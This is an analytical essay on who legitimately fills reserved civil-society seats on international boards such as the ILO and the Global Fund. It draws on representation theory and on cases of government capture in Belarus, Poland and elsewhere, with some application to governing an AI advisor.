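Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, points out that "accountability" can also mean giving an account, or explaining one's decisions to the people they concern. The Developing Country NGO Delegation does this when it reports on Global Fund meetings, but the reports give readers no power to dismiss anyone. Mansbridge argues that people need less of that power if they choose a representative who already shares their aims. Her argument supports an NGO's claim to represent people only if those people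 do the choosing.

### "Who elected Oxfam?"

The Economist asked this question in 2000, after protesters shut down world trade talks in Seattle. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* quotes the magazine's complaint that non-governmental groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". The groups claimed to act for the world's poor, yet the higher labour standards they demanded might drive factories out of poor countries.

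Rubenstein, in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), cites a sharper version of this objection by Michael Edwards, a writer on NGOs. Edwards argued that if the Seattle protesters were wrong about trade, the mistake would harm not them but farmers who had never heard of Christian Aid or Save the Children, perhaps for generations. A minister who ruins farmers may at least lose their votes, but an NGO's donors mostly live elsewhere and may never learn of the harm.

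In *Global Governance*, the legal scholar Kenneth Anderson (2008) extended the objection to the institutions that invite NGOs in, criticising the way the United Nations and "global civil society" rely on each other for legitimacy. Brookings (2016) summarises the view of several scholars who share this suspicion. The argument is that the UN has no voters of its own, so it treats NGOs as the voice of the world's people. The NGOs then cite their place at the UN as proof that they speak for those people, though neither the UN nor the NGOs have asked them. On this view, an NGO may still offer facts or argue for a cause, but its expertise and sincerity do not give it a mandate.

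Treating civil society members' participation as public consent would be a more serious mistake if those members could vote. An AI advisor's board could pick the members itself and then cite their votes as evidence of public consent, without having consulted anyone outside the board.

The objection has less force where governments are unelected too. The Economist limited its comparison to the West, where governments answer to voters. Elsewhere a minister may have no better mandate than an NGO, although the minister can at least carry out what the board decides. Even in democracies, as Montanaro notes, a voter has only one ballot to judge a whole party programme, and people outside the country's borders have none, however much its decisions affect them.

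### Claims that people can accept or refuse

The British political theorist Michael Saward denies that elections are the only source of representation. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others accept or reject. The claim has five parts. For example, a network of people with HIV (the maker) might tell the Global Fund's board (the audience) that its delegate (the subject) stands for patients whose main need is cheaper drugs (the object). The actual patients (the referent) are more varied, and some may worry more about losing their jobs if an employer learns of their illness.

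Elected politicians also make claims about what their voters are like. In the 2005 British election the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward takes the result as a sign that much of the public did not recognise itself in that description. A claim can silence people by attributing to them views they have not expressed, but it can also give them something to respond to, as when a constituent replies, "who are you to tell me what I want?"

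A board may welcome a delegate whom the people concerned would reject. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, therefore holds that democratic legitimacy depends on continuing acceptance by the appropriate constituency, under reasonably open and uncoerced conditions. By this standard, low support in a free country is good evidence against a delegate, but even high support is weak evidence for one in a police state.

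Some critics call this approach a "normative dead end", arguing that people's wishes are a poor check on representatives who help to shape those wishes. The theorist Lisa Disch answers that we should examine how people came to hold their preferences, including who had the means to make claims and who had a chance to respond. That is a reasonable test where newspapers and associations are free, but it gives a board no guidance on people who cannot speak openly.

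Saward's second-best rule for such cases is to favour those working to create the conditions for a free choice. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who was killed for campaigning for marginalised groups, and Aung San Suu Kyi, who campaigned against military rule in Myanmar. Her later career shows how far the rule can mislead. In 2017, while she led the civilian government, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In 2019 she defended the country against a charge of genocide at the International Court of Justice. Her work for democracy had been good evidence that she spoke for many people in Myanmar, but not that she spoke for everyone there.

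Montanaro turns the idea of a claim into a test for self-appointed representatives, her term for people or groups who claim to speak for others without being elected or holding state office. Martin Luther King was one, and so is the musician Bono, who has lobbied the leaders of rich countries on behalf of Africans affected by debt and disease. Montanaro counts Bono as a representative because those leaders received him as one, and then asks whether he is a democratic one.

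For Montanaro, the answer depends first on two groups. The claimed constituency is the people a representative claims to speak for. The authorising constituency is the people who can approve the representative's actions and call the representative to account. Bono, who claimed to speak for Africans, looked for authorisation to the members of his organisation, ONE, which had more than seven million in 2016. If most of them were sympathisers in rich countries, the two groups hardly overlapped. He might still do Africans good, but not in a way that Montanaro would recognise as democratic. She also asks how a representative affects the claimed constituency and everyone else, because successful advocacy for one group can harm another.

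A board could apply the overlap test to any organisation that applies for a seat, by comparing the people it claims to speak for with the people who elect its leaders. Fossheim and Vollaard list ways to bring the two groups closer together without a general election, such as petitions, protests, internal procedures for nominating delegates, and reporting back through meetings and websites. Of these, only the nomination procedures let anyone directly control who holds the seat.

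In *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), Terry Macdonald argues that any organisation that holds public power should be under democratic control, including NGOs, companies and international bodies. Macdonald develops the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For Macdonald, the people whose lives a particular power constrains are its stakeholders, and they can form a constituency across national borders. They don't need elections if they have other effective ways to give a representative power and take it away.

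This would suit an institution whose decisions cross borders, but its constituencies would be hard to define. If an AI advisor refused questions about plant diseases to prevent biological attacks, the stakeholders would include farmers who lost a crop as a result, and nobody could list those farmers beforehand.

### Judging how NGOs use power

Rubenstein thinks people in this debate are wrong to judge international NGOs as representatives. Most of these NGOs deny that they represent anyone. In one survey fewer than 10% claimed to speak for the global South or its NGOs, and when Rubenstein searched the websites of fifteen of the largest in 2012, none claimed to represent the poor. An organisation accused of representing people badly can reply that it never tried to represent them. Much of what NGOs do, such as publishing research or pressing politicians to keep their promises, isn't representation.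 Rubenstein would instead judge NGOs by whether they misuse their power, and illustrates the difference with two cases.

In 2010 a US law required companies to show that minerals in their products had not helped finance conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two NGOs, the American ENOUGH and the British Global Witness, helped write it. Academics and activists warned that mining companies would simply leave. Congolese organisations later estimated that the law had seriously harmed five to twelve million miners and dependants, though ENOUGH disputes that it did more harm than good.

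In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs published a report saying that Ghana's national health insurance might cover as little as 18% of the population, while official figures implied 62%. The insurance authority called the research sloppy, but later changed its method and arrived at a figure much lower than 62%.

From these cases Rubenstein derives four principles:

1. NGOs should not seriously damage the basic interests of poor and marginalised people.
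2. They should avoid displacing those people or their more legitimate representatives. ENOUGH and Global Witness influenced who spoke at an official discussion of the minerals law, and Congolese critics went largely unheard.
3. They should limit their capacity for arbitrary interference, meaning the power to affect people greatly without any pressure to take their interests into account.
4. They should be wary of offers that poorer partners accept only because injustice has left them without a better one.

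Oxfam did better on the third principle largely because Ghana is a democracy with an active civil society. Officials and local groups publicly challenged the report, which restrained Oxfam even though no Ghanaian had elected it.

An organisation that accepts a board seat reserved for a particular population can no longer deny that it represents them. Its vote also gives it the power to affect people who cannot respond, especially if that vote could complete a blocking minority. Rubenstein's principles would then apply alongside the test of representation. They cover a harm that Montanaro's overlap test could miss, since an NGO with the full support of its own constituency might still vote to ruin another. They are less useful for deciding who should have the seat, except that an NGO should step aside when a more legitimate representative can take it.

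### Four grounds for a seat

Organisations mostly base their claims to seats on their members, experience or knowledge. A citizens' assembly offers a fourth basis, selection by lot.

| Ground | Who authorises the delegate | Whom it leaves out | Who could remove a bad delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, as in a union | The members | People who cannot or do not join | The members, at an election |
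| Shared experience, as in a patients' network | Others with the same experience, if they have an organisation | People who must hide the experience, or whose lives differ in other ways | The organisation, if its rules allow recall |
| Expertise or advocacy, as in an NGO | The NGO's own governing board | People whose problems attract no money or staff | That board, perhaps under pressure from donors |
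| Selection by lot, as in a citizens' assembly | Nobody in particular; everyone on the list has a chance | People missing from the list, and most small groups by chance | Organisers, for misconduct; otherwise the term runs out |

Membership comes closest to Pitkin's formal account because members can elect a leader and replace her. A board can also compare the size of rival organisations. But most of the world's workers belong to no union, and a street trader or domestic servant may find it almost impossible to join one, so counting members favours groups that were already able to organise. A union that claims to speak for all workers also has a reason to side with its members when their interests conflict with those of people looking for work.

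The political theorist Anne Phillips argues that members of excluded groups raise interests that others overlook. A person who has had to choose between a clinic appointment and a day's pay, for example, may notice a problem that no one has written down. Mansbridge finds representatives who share a group's experience most useful where the group has reason to distrust outsiders or has not yet worked out what it wants.

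Pitkin objected that representation based on shared experience leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A delegate with HIV still shares that experience after voting badly, so it is not grounds for removing him. Iris Marion Young added that no one shares every experience of a group. In her example, a Latino politician may speak for straight Latinos and overlook gay ones. People who would face arrest or violence if they revealed their illness cannot take the seat.

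An advocacy NGO can provide research and lawyers, keep track of past promises, and take up a cause before the people affected have organised. But NGOs are unevenly distributed. Diplomatic Courier reports that fewer than 15% of those accredited to the UN in the mid-2000s were in the global South, and that the share had not improved since. According to CIVICUS's *Towards a democratic multilateralism*, international institutions add to the imbalance by favouring larger, wealthier or less critical groups when they consult. Expertise is also a better reason to give an NGO a voice than a vote, since an expert who is right can persuade the others. Expertise would matter even less on the board of an advisor that knew more than any human expert, although an NGO might know of abuses that nobody had reported.

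Selection by lot gives everyone on the list the same chance of a place, whatever their wealth or connections, and nobody has to campaign. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly in Canada brought together ordinary residents to assess the province's electoral system and design another. Its members could represent their fellow citizens by resembling them, without belonging to any organisation. They could also change their minds after hearing the evidence, which a union delegate with instructions may be unable to do.

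In Noema, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a three-stage public consultation on AI. AI companies would first use their own models to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft statement of principles within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could amend or replace the draft. The online stage has some precedent in Meta's 2022 discussion of harassment in virtual reality, which brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries.

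Landemore concedes that a document drawn from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. This is only partly reassuring, because the correction often took more than a century. The models that summarised people's answers could also distort them. When The Economist compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries, the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

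Accountability is the hardest problem for a lottery, because neither voters nor an organisation can remove the people it selects. Short terms limit the damage one bad member can do, and a large assembly limits each member's influence. A single board seat filled by lot would have only the protection of a short term.

### A people whose government denies that they exist

Suppose that two million hill people live in a country of 50 million whose government denies that they exist as a people. The census has no category for them, and the police arrest anyone who organises in their name. About 100,000 more live abroad. A consortium reserves one board seat for them and has to decide who should fill it.

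Membership would favour the exiles, since no association can operate openly at home. If 20,000 exiles joined one and elected a delegate, they could also remove her. But they would make up 1% of the people she claimed to represent, and they would not be the ones imprisoned if her speeches provoked a wave of arrests in the hills.

A woman who fled last year could claim the seat on the basis of shared experience. She would know which schools had banned the language and how the police found people, but her knowledge would go out of date, and taking the seat could expose her relatives to revenge. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an outsider may be justified in speaking for a group when its members cannot attend or when speaking would put them in serious danger. Both could be true of the hill people, so they might do better with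 an outsider as their delegate.

A human rights NGO could supply such a person. It could also collect interviews, recordings of the language and satellite pictures of destroyed villages to prove that the people exist without naming any of them. The NGO still wouldn't know from this evidence whether they wanted independence, equal citizenship or to be left alone. Under Rubenstein's principle on displacement, it should hold the seat only until the hill people could fill it themselves, and its donors might have to accept losing an influential position.

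A lottery needs a list of names. The government would refuse to make one, and if it did, the police could use it against the people on it. A worldwide draw of 1,000 people from eight billion would have about a 22% chance of picking even one of the two million. A draw among registered refugees would be practical and would stop exile leaders from giving the seat to their friends, but it would still leave out everyone in the hills.

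Under all four methods, the great majority of the hill people would not have authorised their delegate and would have no way to remove her. Even if the government relented and held an official election, that might not solve the problem. Saward gives the example of a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal Australians, which failed partly because the government had created and funded them and partly because they had weak ties to Aboriginal communities.

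Montanaro argues in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* that someone can begin to speak for a people before it has organised or given its consent. The claim to speak for them can itself lead people to see themselves as a group, and then to accept or reject the speaker. But some hill villages might reject the idea that they are one people. A hostile neighbouring state might also exaggerate their unity, or invent a people, to gain a friendly vote. The board would need evidence on these points from someone other than the applicant.

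Salkin places part of the responsibility on the audience, which here is the board. Before treating someone as a group's representative, the board should have good reason to believe that she knows enough about the group, is willing to speak for it, and has or would have its authorisation. It should also have dealt with any particular reason to distrust her. Hypothetical authorisation matters most for the hill people, because the board could only estimate whether they would give it, perhaps by interviewing new refugees each year.

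Such an estimate would justify some votes better than others. The delegate could fairly oppose a rule that let the government use the advisor to identify hill people by their accents, because hardly any of them would want it. She would have a much weaker right to trade their claim to land for some other benefit, because the people who lost the land could neither approve the bargain nor dismiss her for making it.

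## Who picks the people in these seats, and can governments or funders capture them?

In the ILO, governments nominate the worker and employer delegates, who are supposed to be free to vote against them. Governments must agree their nominations with the most representative unions and employers' organisations, and others can challenge the choice. Even so, governments have repeatedly captured workers' seats, often after crushing the independent unions. At the Global Fund, NGOs and communities choose their own board members. This gives governments less opportunity to capture seats, but outsiders have no formal way to contest a delegation's choice.

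### Two ways to fill a seat

Article 3 of the ILO Constitution requires governments to choose non-government delegates and advisers in agreement with the relevant organizations, but only "if such organizations exist". The government sends the names to Geneva, so a union cannot send a delegate by itself, however many members it has. A government that sends a workers' delegate without any union's agreement breaks the rule, unless it can show that the country has no suitable union.

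Under Article 7.2 of the Global Fund's bylaws, each group represented on the board decides how to choose its board members, with reference to any minimum standards the board adopts. Members normally serve for two years.

Self-selection protects well against a hostile government but less well against an inner circle that keeps choosing its friends. The bylaws contain no equivalent of the ILO's credentials challenge. If a network of tuberculosis patients believed that the Communities delegation had chosen its board member unfairly, the network could complain to the delegation or to the board's ethics and governance committee, but it could not force a vote.

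### A challenge, from protest to vote

The ILO does not investigate nominations on its own initiative. *What is the substance of tripartism in the international labour organisation?* (1977), a legal study of disputes over credentials, notes that effective scrutiny requires a protest. The process then has three steps:

1. An objector, often a union that the government passed over, writes to the Credentials Committee, which has one government member, one employer and one worker.
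2. The committee can dismiss the objection as inadmissible, but only unanimously. Otherwise it reports to the Conference and may propose that the Conference refuse the delegate.
3. The Conference decides. Refusal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, the same share as a new convention.

South Africa's case went through these steps several times. In 1955 the newly founded South African Congress of Trade Unions (SACTU) told the committee that a body's openness to all races should count when deciding whether it was representative. The committee first considered the argument in 1959. It accepted that race was relevant, but held that this could not make up for SACTU's small membership, even though the government had consulted white organisations that were no bigger.

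In the same year, the committee gave itself more discretion by saying that it might not propose refusal even if it found a nomination "not strictly in accordance with the Constitution."

Objectors challenged the South African delegate again in 1963. A minority of the committee proposed action against him, and the Conference adopted the proposal. South Africa left the ILO a few months before the 1964 Conference. The complaint was essentially the same as before, but the objectors now had more votes because many newly independent African states, united in opposing apartheid, had joined the ILO.

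### The Dutch delegate of 1921

Most countries have several union federations, and Article 3 does not explain what a government should do when they disagree. The Netherlands had five in 1921, one of which refused to cooperate with anyone. The largest was socialist, but the government nominated a Catholic, P. J. S. Serrarens, with the agreement of three smaller federations that together had more members than the largest.

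The largest federation objected, as did the International Federation of Trade Unions. The Conference voted unanimously to seek a legal ruling, so the Governing Body asked the Council of the League of Nations to refer the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Conference had wanted to know what rules governments should follow in general, but the Council asked only whether the Netherlands had nominated this delegate correctly.

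The Court ruled in the government's favour on 31 July 1922, in its first advisory opinion, according to the International Court of Justice's *Series B*. It held that governments should try to reach agreement with all the most representative organisations, but if that proves impossible, they may rely on a group of organisations that together represent more workers than the largest one. Membership is an important test of which organisations are most representative, but not the only one, and the answer depends on conditions in each country.

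The ruling prevents one federation from vetoing every candidate but its own, but it also lets a government choose which federations to work with. If the largest federation has 45% of a country's union members and three others together have 55%, a government that finds the largest too critical can work with the other three every year.

A government may also dispute the membership figures. When France's largest federation, the CGT, contested a nomination in 1948, it claimed to represent 80% of organised workers. The government replied that the CGT had slightly fewer members than the other federations combined, which would have made the case like the Dutch one. No clear figures existed to settle the dispute. From 1953 two of the CGT's rivals took turns in the seat. Italy's three main federations also rotated between 1968 and 1974, so each had a term.

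### Removing the rival

Serrarens and his opponents all came from genuine unions, but Article 3 gives much less protection where a government has left no genuine union to consult. In 1950 Venezuela dissolved its most representative workers' organisations, then told the ILO that it "was obliged to appoint the workers' delegate" from local ones.

A government can even benefit from doing this because of the words "if such organizations exist". If the Conference disqualifies the only legal federation because the state controls it, the country has no representative organisation, and the government can argue that it may nominate anyone. Versions of this argument helped the Soviet Union's delegate in 1937 and Spain's in 1956. When objectors challenged Portugal's delegate in 1961, the committee said it lacked jurisdiction.

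Protest has sometimes worked even when no delegate was refused a seat. In 1933 Nazi Germany sent Robert Ley to Geneva as its workers' delegate, along with Wilhelm Leuschner, a leader of the former free unions. Germany wanted Leuschner to praise the regime in public, but he would not. Ley caused a diplomatic incident, the other workers' delegates protested fiercely, and Germany failed to win recognition for its new labour organisation.

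The committee was not entirely neutral either. For decades its worker member always came from one side of the international labour movement, from the International Federation of Trade Unions until 1944 and from the non-communist camp after that. A communist federation therefore had reason to doubt that it would get a fair hearing, even when its complaint was sound.

A government that controls its worker and employer delegates has all four of its country's votes instead of two. At full attendance, 250 votes can block a convention. That takes 125 governments if each controls only its own two votes, but 63 if each controls all four.

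### Belarus

Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a Belarusian trade unionist, has sat on the ILO's Governing Body while the state sent a different unionist to the Conference. He led the country's independent federation, the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP). After mass pro-democracy protests in 2020, the government dismantled all independent unions and jailed dozens of their leaders and activists, according to IndustriALL's *Fight for jailed Belarusian unionists continues* (2026). Police arrested Yarashuk in April 2022. Scoop's *Belarus* reports that the Supreme Court rejected his appeal and those of two colleagues on 24 March 2023.

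He was already a member of the Governing Body and remained one in prison. His government could stop him from attending but could not remove him, because the workers' delegates from all countries elect the worker members.

In 2023 the ILO invoked Article 33 of its Constitution against Belarus, which had ignored a commission of inquiry dating from 2003. The article lets the Governing Body recommend measures against such a country, and Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham ‘social dialogue’ were once again discussed* notes that the ILO had used it only once before. Belarus still refused to admit an ILO mission or let independent doctors examine imprisoned unionists. In 2025 its delegation, backed by Russia and China, demanded a vote on a committee's conclusions about the country, according to Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian opposition news site.

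Yarashuk spent three and a half years in prison. The authorities took his passport when they released him, so he addressed the Governing Body online in November 2025. On 24 November, the body demanded that Belarus return the passports and restore the pensions of Yarashuk and another union leader, Henadz Fiadynich (Reform.news' *ILO Demands That Belarusian Authorities Return Passports to Former Political Prisoners*). Both the employers' group and the workers' group supported the resolution, Salidarnast reports.

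By 4 June 2026 he was able to join a demonstration in Geneva, where he told the crowd that its support had freed him. Union pressure may well have helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because Belarus was also releasing political prisoners in negotiations with the United States.

At the Conference, Belarus's official workers' delegation came from the Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus (FPB), which the government controls. Critics took the matter to the Credentials Committee. The European Union urged Belarus to agree its nominations with "genuine and independent" organisations and expressed concern about the FPB's strong dependence on the authorities. In another EU statement, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) called the committee's considerations "yet another indication" that the FPB lacks independence.

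Belarus had dissolved the BKDP, so it could claim, much as Venezuela had, that no other organisation was left to consult. Refusing the FPB delegate would have removed one vote from the government's side and also taken away the employer delegate's vote, but it would not have given Yarashuk's members a vote.

### When unions stop complaining

Belarus is an extreme case, but a study of union complaints suggests that milder repression also has an effect. Unions can send the ILO's Committee of Experts their own account of how a government applies a convention it has ratified. In *Critical, co-opted, coerced?*, Debre and Koliev collected these complaints for 1994 to 2023 under eight fundamental conventions, which cover freedom of association and collective bargaining, forced labour, discrimination and child labour.

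For each country, year and convention, the study recorded whether any union had complained. It tested whether a complaint was more or less likely if the country had been going through a substantial and lasting decline in electoral democracy the year before. It separately analysed autocracies that were becoming harsher and democracies that were eroding. The models for national unions compared each country with itself over time and controlled for trade, foreign investment, income, population and the government's ideology.

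The table converts their results into changes in the odds of a complaint. The rows marked "freedom" cover only the two conventions on freedom of association and collective bargaining.

| Who complained, and about what | Autocracies becoming harsher | Eroding democracies |
|---|---|---|
| National unions, all eight conventions | 17% lower (not significant) | 27% higher |
| National unions, freedom | 41% lower | 28% higher (not significant) |
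| International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), freedom | 4% higher (not significant) | 3% lower (not significant) |
| National employers' organisations, freedom | 24% lower (not significant) | 19% higher (not significant) |

The odds of a union complaint fall most clearly on the right to organise, the subject most dangerous to an autocrat. The estimated 41% fall in the odds would cut a one-in-five chance that some union complains in a given year to about 13%, but the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. In eroding democracies, the rise is about the same size for the two freedom conventions as for all eight, but there are fewer cases to estimate it from.

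Unions in a weakening democracy seem to complain to Geneva while they still can, but unions in an autocracy that is becoming more repressive seem to go quiet when they have the most to complain about. An outside observer who counted complaints could easily mistake that silence for improvement.

Debre and Koliev expected that international federations might speak for national unions that could not speak for themselves, but found no sign that they did. The evidence that federations don't complain more is weaker than the evidence that national unions fall silent. The result is consistent with the International Trade Union Confederation's odds of complaining about a hardening autocracy rising by almost half or falling by a quarter. The table for the federations also lists no country controls, although according to the text every model includes them.

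The study is a conference draft with at least one obvious error. Its discrimination results give identical figures for autocracies and democracies, so that comparison is unusable. The study also cannot show whether unions fell silent because governments had bought, frightened or banned them, and it measures complaints rather than votes. Even so, the pattern fits Koenig-Archibugi's finding that delegations from democracies split their votes more often.

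On a board with reserved seats, the three causes need different remedies. A secret ballot might let a frightened delegate vote freely, but it would not change the vote of a delegate whom the government has bought, and it would not help a banned organisation, which would not be there to vote.

### NGOs that belong to a government

A government can also create an organisation to fill the seat. Debre and Koliev describe government-organised NGOs as a way to imitate civil society while keeping it under control. These bodies present themselves as independent but are set up or directed by a government. Observers noted their spread as early as the 2000s, when authoritarian governments were under pressure to democratise. Such a government could point to hundreds of registered associations while controlling all of them.

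A committee of 19 governments recommends which NGOs should receive UN consultative status, which gives them access to many UN meetings. The committee can recommend a friendly organisation with little scrutiny and delay a critical one by asking repeated questions. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that dozens of Chinese NGOs with this status had close ties to the state or the Communist Party. It also described people from such groups monitoring and intimidating China's critics at UN meetings in Geneva.

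These groups have no vote at the UN, so they mostly do harm by taking up speaking time, distorting the record, and endangering the people they watch. A voting seat would give a government more reason to create them. Suppose 60 independent NGOs each have one vote to elect a board member. A government could take the seat by registering 61 new associations, without breaking any rule. Weighting votes by membership would not help much if the government could also enrol its civil servants as members.

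Somebody therefore has to decide which organisations are genuine. Governments would be the wrong judges, as the UN committee illustrates. Existing members of the constituency know the field better, but they have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

### Who pays the delegate

Funding gives governments and donors a less visible form of influence. Article 13 of the ILO Constitution makes each country pay the travel and living expenses of its Conference delegates, including the worker and employer delegates, unless the ILO and the UN agree on another arrangement. A union leader who plans to criticise a ministry at the Conference may therefore depend on that ministry for her air fare.

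The same article suspends the vote of a country that owes two years' contributions or more. It makes no exception for worker and employer delegates, so they can lose their votes over a debt that only their government can pay. A government would rarely withhold payment to silence them, because it would lose its own votes too. The Conference can restore the votes by a two-thirds majority if the country fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

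At the Global Fund, the conflict of interest is closer to the board's main work, because the board approves grants and NGOs carry out some of the programmes they fund. A board member whose employer relies on this money has a reason to avoid offending the Fund's staff or its largest donors, and may be more reluctant than a patient would be to support moving money elsewhere.

The seat for NGOs from rich countries adds a further risk because it belongs to the implementer group. If the NGO holding it got most of its income from its own government, that government could gain influence in both the donor and implementer groups. A donor that could count on both NGO seats would need only five more votes to reach the implementer group's threshold of seven.

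Despite these incentives, an NGO may still vote against a funder it depends on. Some donors fund advocacy because they want to hear criticism. But the people a delegate represents cannot judge the risk unless they know who funds the NGO. The Fund's bylaws do not themselves require NGOs to publish their sources of income. The bylaws leave conflicts of interest to separate ethics policies, which a board committee oversees.

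### What protects a seat

Election by colleagues from other countries has the best record of resisting capture by governments. It kept Yarashuk on the Governing Body when his state had jailed him and was sending someone else to the Conference. It also kept out people whom the other delegates regarded as agents of a state. Louis writes that when the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, every effort was made to prevent the election of a Soviet worker or employer to the Governing Body.

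The same practice can continue after the reason for it is gone. The exclusion of Russian employers, for example, lasted for years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The electors were judging a country's politics as much as any candidate's independence, and a worker from a distrusted country had little chance to prove them wrong.

A second safeguard would require an organisation to be free before it counts as representative. The ILO came close to this in 1945, when the work of its Credentials Committee produced the principle that agreement between a government and a union presumes "conditions of liberty". But by 1977, every later objection that relied on this principle had failed. Four of these objections, starting in 1947, were against Argentina, and each time the committee found the evidence insufficient.

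In 1976 the ILO included a similar test in Convention No. 144, which requires governments to consult workers and employers at home. Only organisations "enjoying the right of freedom of association" count. Applying that definition to Conference delegates would exclude a federation like the FPB. The seat might then stay empty for years, but at least the government would not gain an extra vote.

The test would need investigators who could work without evidence from an objector, because the people who know most about a captured union are often in prison. The ILO's commission of inquiry did this kind of work on Belarus, but the ILO did not use Article 33 until twenty years after the commission was created.

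Rules on money have less of a track record. A board could pay travel costs from its common budget, publish each delegate's sources of income, and keep delegates out of decisions on grants to their own employers. Common funding would end the ministry's control over the air fare, but it would also make every delegation dependent on whoever approves the board's budget, which at the Global Fund is the board itself.

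## Can these seats speak for people whom governments or membership rules leave out?

People silenced by their own government have sometimes won a hearing through non-state seats, usually because someone who already held a seat took up their case. People in non-member countries and peoples without a state have had less success. Many workers are left out even though they live in a member country, because they belong to no organisation that could send a delegate.

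### Solidarity in Geneva

Solidarity, Poland's first independent trade union under communism, grew out of shipyard strikes in August 1980. By January 1981 about 9.5 million workers had joined. The ILO's Director-General, Francis Blanchard, went to Warsaw ten days before the ILO's Conference opened that June to discuss including the union in Poland's delegation, and the government agreed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow faces double embarrassment at ILO meeting in Geneva* describes officials, unionists and reporters crowding around Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, who held a press conference to show his independence.

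Wałęsa could attend the Conference only because his government had nominated him. In December 1981 it imposed martial law, suspended his union, and interned him and thousands of others. Several Western delegations then said they would contest the credentials of any Polish workers' delegation not led by him. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Poland sends no workers to world labor meeting*, Poland avoided a public protest by sending only government officials to the 1982 Conference. The threat kept a government loyalist out of the workers' seat, but it also left Polish workers without a vote while their government kept its two votes.

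Solidarity's exiles got into the workers' delegates' closed meetings through the other delegates, who could invite guests without Poland's permission. In June 1982 Bohdan Cywiński, a former editor of the union's weekly, addressed them. He brought a smuggled paper, signed by Wałęsa in internment, that authorised him to lead a team of seven. The Press' *Soviet walk-out on Solidarity* (1982) reports a Solidarity spokesman's account that the Soviet bloc's worker delegates first tried to drown Cywiński out and then left the room.

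Two workers' delegates, Marc Blondel of France and Liv Buch of Norway, filed a complaint that Poland was breaking two conventions it had ratified, on freedom of association and collective bargaining. *The Polish Case at the ILO* (1984), a newsletter from the exiles' office in Brussels, the Coordinating Office Abroad of NSZZ Solidarność, reports that the Governing Body voted 44 to 6, with 6 abstentions, on 27 May 1983 to set up a commission of inquiry, the first against a country in the Soviet bloc.

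Employers and workers together held 28 seats, so at least 16 of the 44 votes in favour came from governments. Only six members voted no, so governments would have approved the inquiry on their own. The workers' seats mattered earlier, because Blondel and Buch could file their complaint without waiting for a government to act.

Poland boycotted the 1983 Conference in protest (The Christian Science Monitor, *Poles boycott meeting of UN labor organization*, 1983) and did not answer the commission's letters. The hearings went ahead in January 1984. Jerzy Milewski, who ran the Brussels office, sat beside Blondel to help present the case, and Cywiński gave evidence in Wałęsa's name. Blondel had asked Poland's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, to let seven witnesses travel from Poland and return freely, but got no reply. The complainants had proposed 11 of the 20 people who testified.

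The commission found that Poland had violated both conventions. An ILO official conceded that its report was one-sided because it contained no evidence from the Polish government (The Christian Science Monitor, *East bloc assails UN labor agency as Poland threatens to quit*). In November 1984, after the Governing Body accepted the report, Poland gave two years' notice that it would leave the ILO.

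### What the inquiry achieved

Poland never left the ILO, and the ILO's wish to keep it as a member limited what Solidarity could get. Goddeeris (2007), in *Ministerstwo Spraw Zagranicznych „Solidarności”*, a history of the exiles' office, describes the 1987 Conference. The Polish government chose the workers' representatives, none of them from Solidarity. Milewski protested through two international union federations, which Solidarity had joined the year before. The Credentials Committee agreed that Solidarity belonged in the delegation but thought the best remedy was to ask the government to cooperate, so the government's choices kept their places.

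The head of one federation called this an important victory because it recognised Solidarity as representative. Goddeeris calls it a consolation prize and concludes that the ILO was an excellent platform for symbolic victories that had no practical effect. Solidarity remained illegal until 1989, and strikes in 1988 and the government's offer of negotiations probably did far more than the ILO to bring it back.

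Still, the exiles did better at the ILO than in bodies where only governments voted. The UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution on Poland in 1983. France and West Germany supported a new draft in 1984, but it never came to a vote. By 1985 the commission had turned its attention to countries such as Ethiopia and Afghanistan. At the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which included the Soviet bloc and worked by consensus, Solidarity's lobbyists got meetings with Western delegations and some press coverage, but the final text only mildly supported trade union rights.

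This comparison favours the ILO's structure, though other differences could explain part of the result. Poland had ratified specific labour conventions, and the ILO already had a procedure for investigating breaches.

The exiles' right to speak for Polish workers rested on their links with home. Milewski wrote regular reports to Wałęsa and the underground leadership, who could have disowned him. He had much less of a following among other Poles abroad. At most a tenth of the recent arrivals in France, about 300 people, subscribed to the office's free bulletin. Western unions paid for the office and for much of what it sent to Poland. They wanted their donations to go to education, which influenced how the office spent the money. But Milewski did not have to raise money from the exiles or from any government that wanted the case dropped.

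### National committees at the Global Fund

Groups at odds with their government over HIV usually need money as well as a chance to be heard. A country seeking a Global Fund grant normally has a national committee that prepares the request, proposes who will run the programme and oversees the work. The Fund requires these committees to include people living with the diseases it targets and members of "key populations", such as people who inject drugs, sex workers and men who have sex with men. Non-government groups must choose their own committee members through an open, documented process.

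A seat of this kind lets a patients' network object before a request reaches Geneva, where the board's three NGO and community members may know little about one country's clinics. But joining a committee with government officials can be dangerous for someone whose work or sexuality is illegal. The Fund may therefore waive the requirement to include key populations in order to protect individuals. The waiver is sensible, but it is most needed in the places where the committee most needs to hear from these people.

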